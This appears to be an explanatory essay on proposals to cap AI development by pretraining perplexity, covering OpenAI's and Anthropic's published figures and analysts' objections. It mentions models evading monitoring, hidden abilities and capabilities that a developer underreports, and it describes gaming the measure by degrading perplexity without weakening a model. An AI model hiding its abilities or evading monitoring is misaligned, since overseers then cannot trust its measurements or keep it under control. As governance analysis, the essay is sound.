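log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

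where each p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, because developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast, at a rate of about 0.156 a year. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling by about 2 per cent a year to about 14 per cent.

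This does not measure efficiency directly, since a developer can also lower perplexity by using more chips. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who thinks more efficient use of compute explains a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the internet forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The recent pace might then be temporary. Either way, a government that had set a limit on computation in January 2026 would have had reason to revise it within months.

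### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Stanciuc (2026) reported the proposal on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

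A limit on perplexity would stay useful for longer than a limit on computation. If a developer found a way to train a better model on the same chips, the model's perplexity would fall, bringing it closer to the limit. But outsiders can learn a model's perplexity only from its developer or by testing the model, while they can photograph a data centre. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

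OpenAI calculated its published scores on text from its own private code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The scores are therefore declarations. They may well be accurate, and publishing them gave competitors useful information, which is some evidence of good faith. Mowshowitz adds that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because developers divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

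Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but listed three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit. One is that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code through feedback on their attempts. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

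Kaplan also objected that a developer could easily game the measure by making a model's perplexity worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate this with a deliberately silly example. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its measured perplexity would be infinite. They expect auditors to notice that trick at once but worry about subtler ones. To catch those, auditors would have to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities hidden by the developer. Even then they might disagree about what counted as cheating, since developers also change their methods for innocent reasons.

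Kaplan's remaining objection was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer than perplexity to what people fear, but they would be no easier for outsiders to check, because a developer could underreport them too.

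Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as a first step, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They are more worried that companies would keep finding better training methods and hold them in reserve. If a company then broke the limit, or a thief passed the methods on, AI abilities could jump very quickly. The Soviet plants kept ready for wartime production posed a similar danger.

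The November and December exchange was between two American companies, which could settle much of this by admitting the same auditors. An agreement between the United States and China would require each government to let foreign inspectors examine its companies' training data and run their best models on test material the developers had never seen. The inspectors could test only the models they knew about, and would depend on the count of chips or on an insider to learn of any others.
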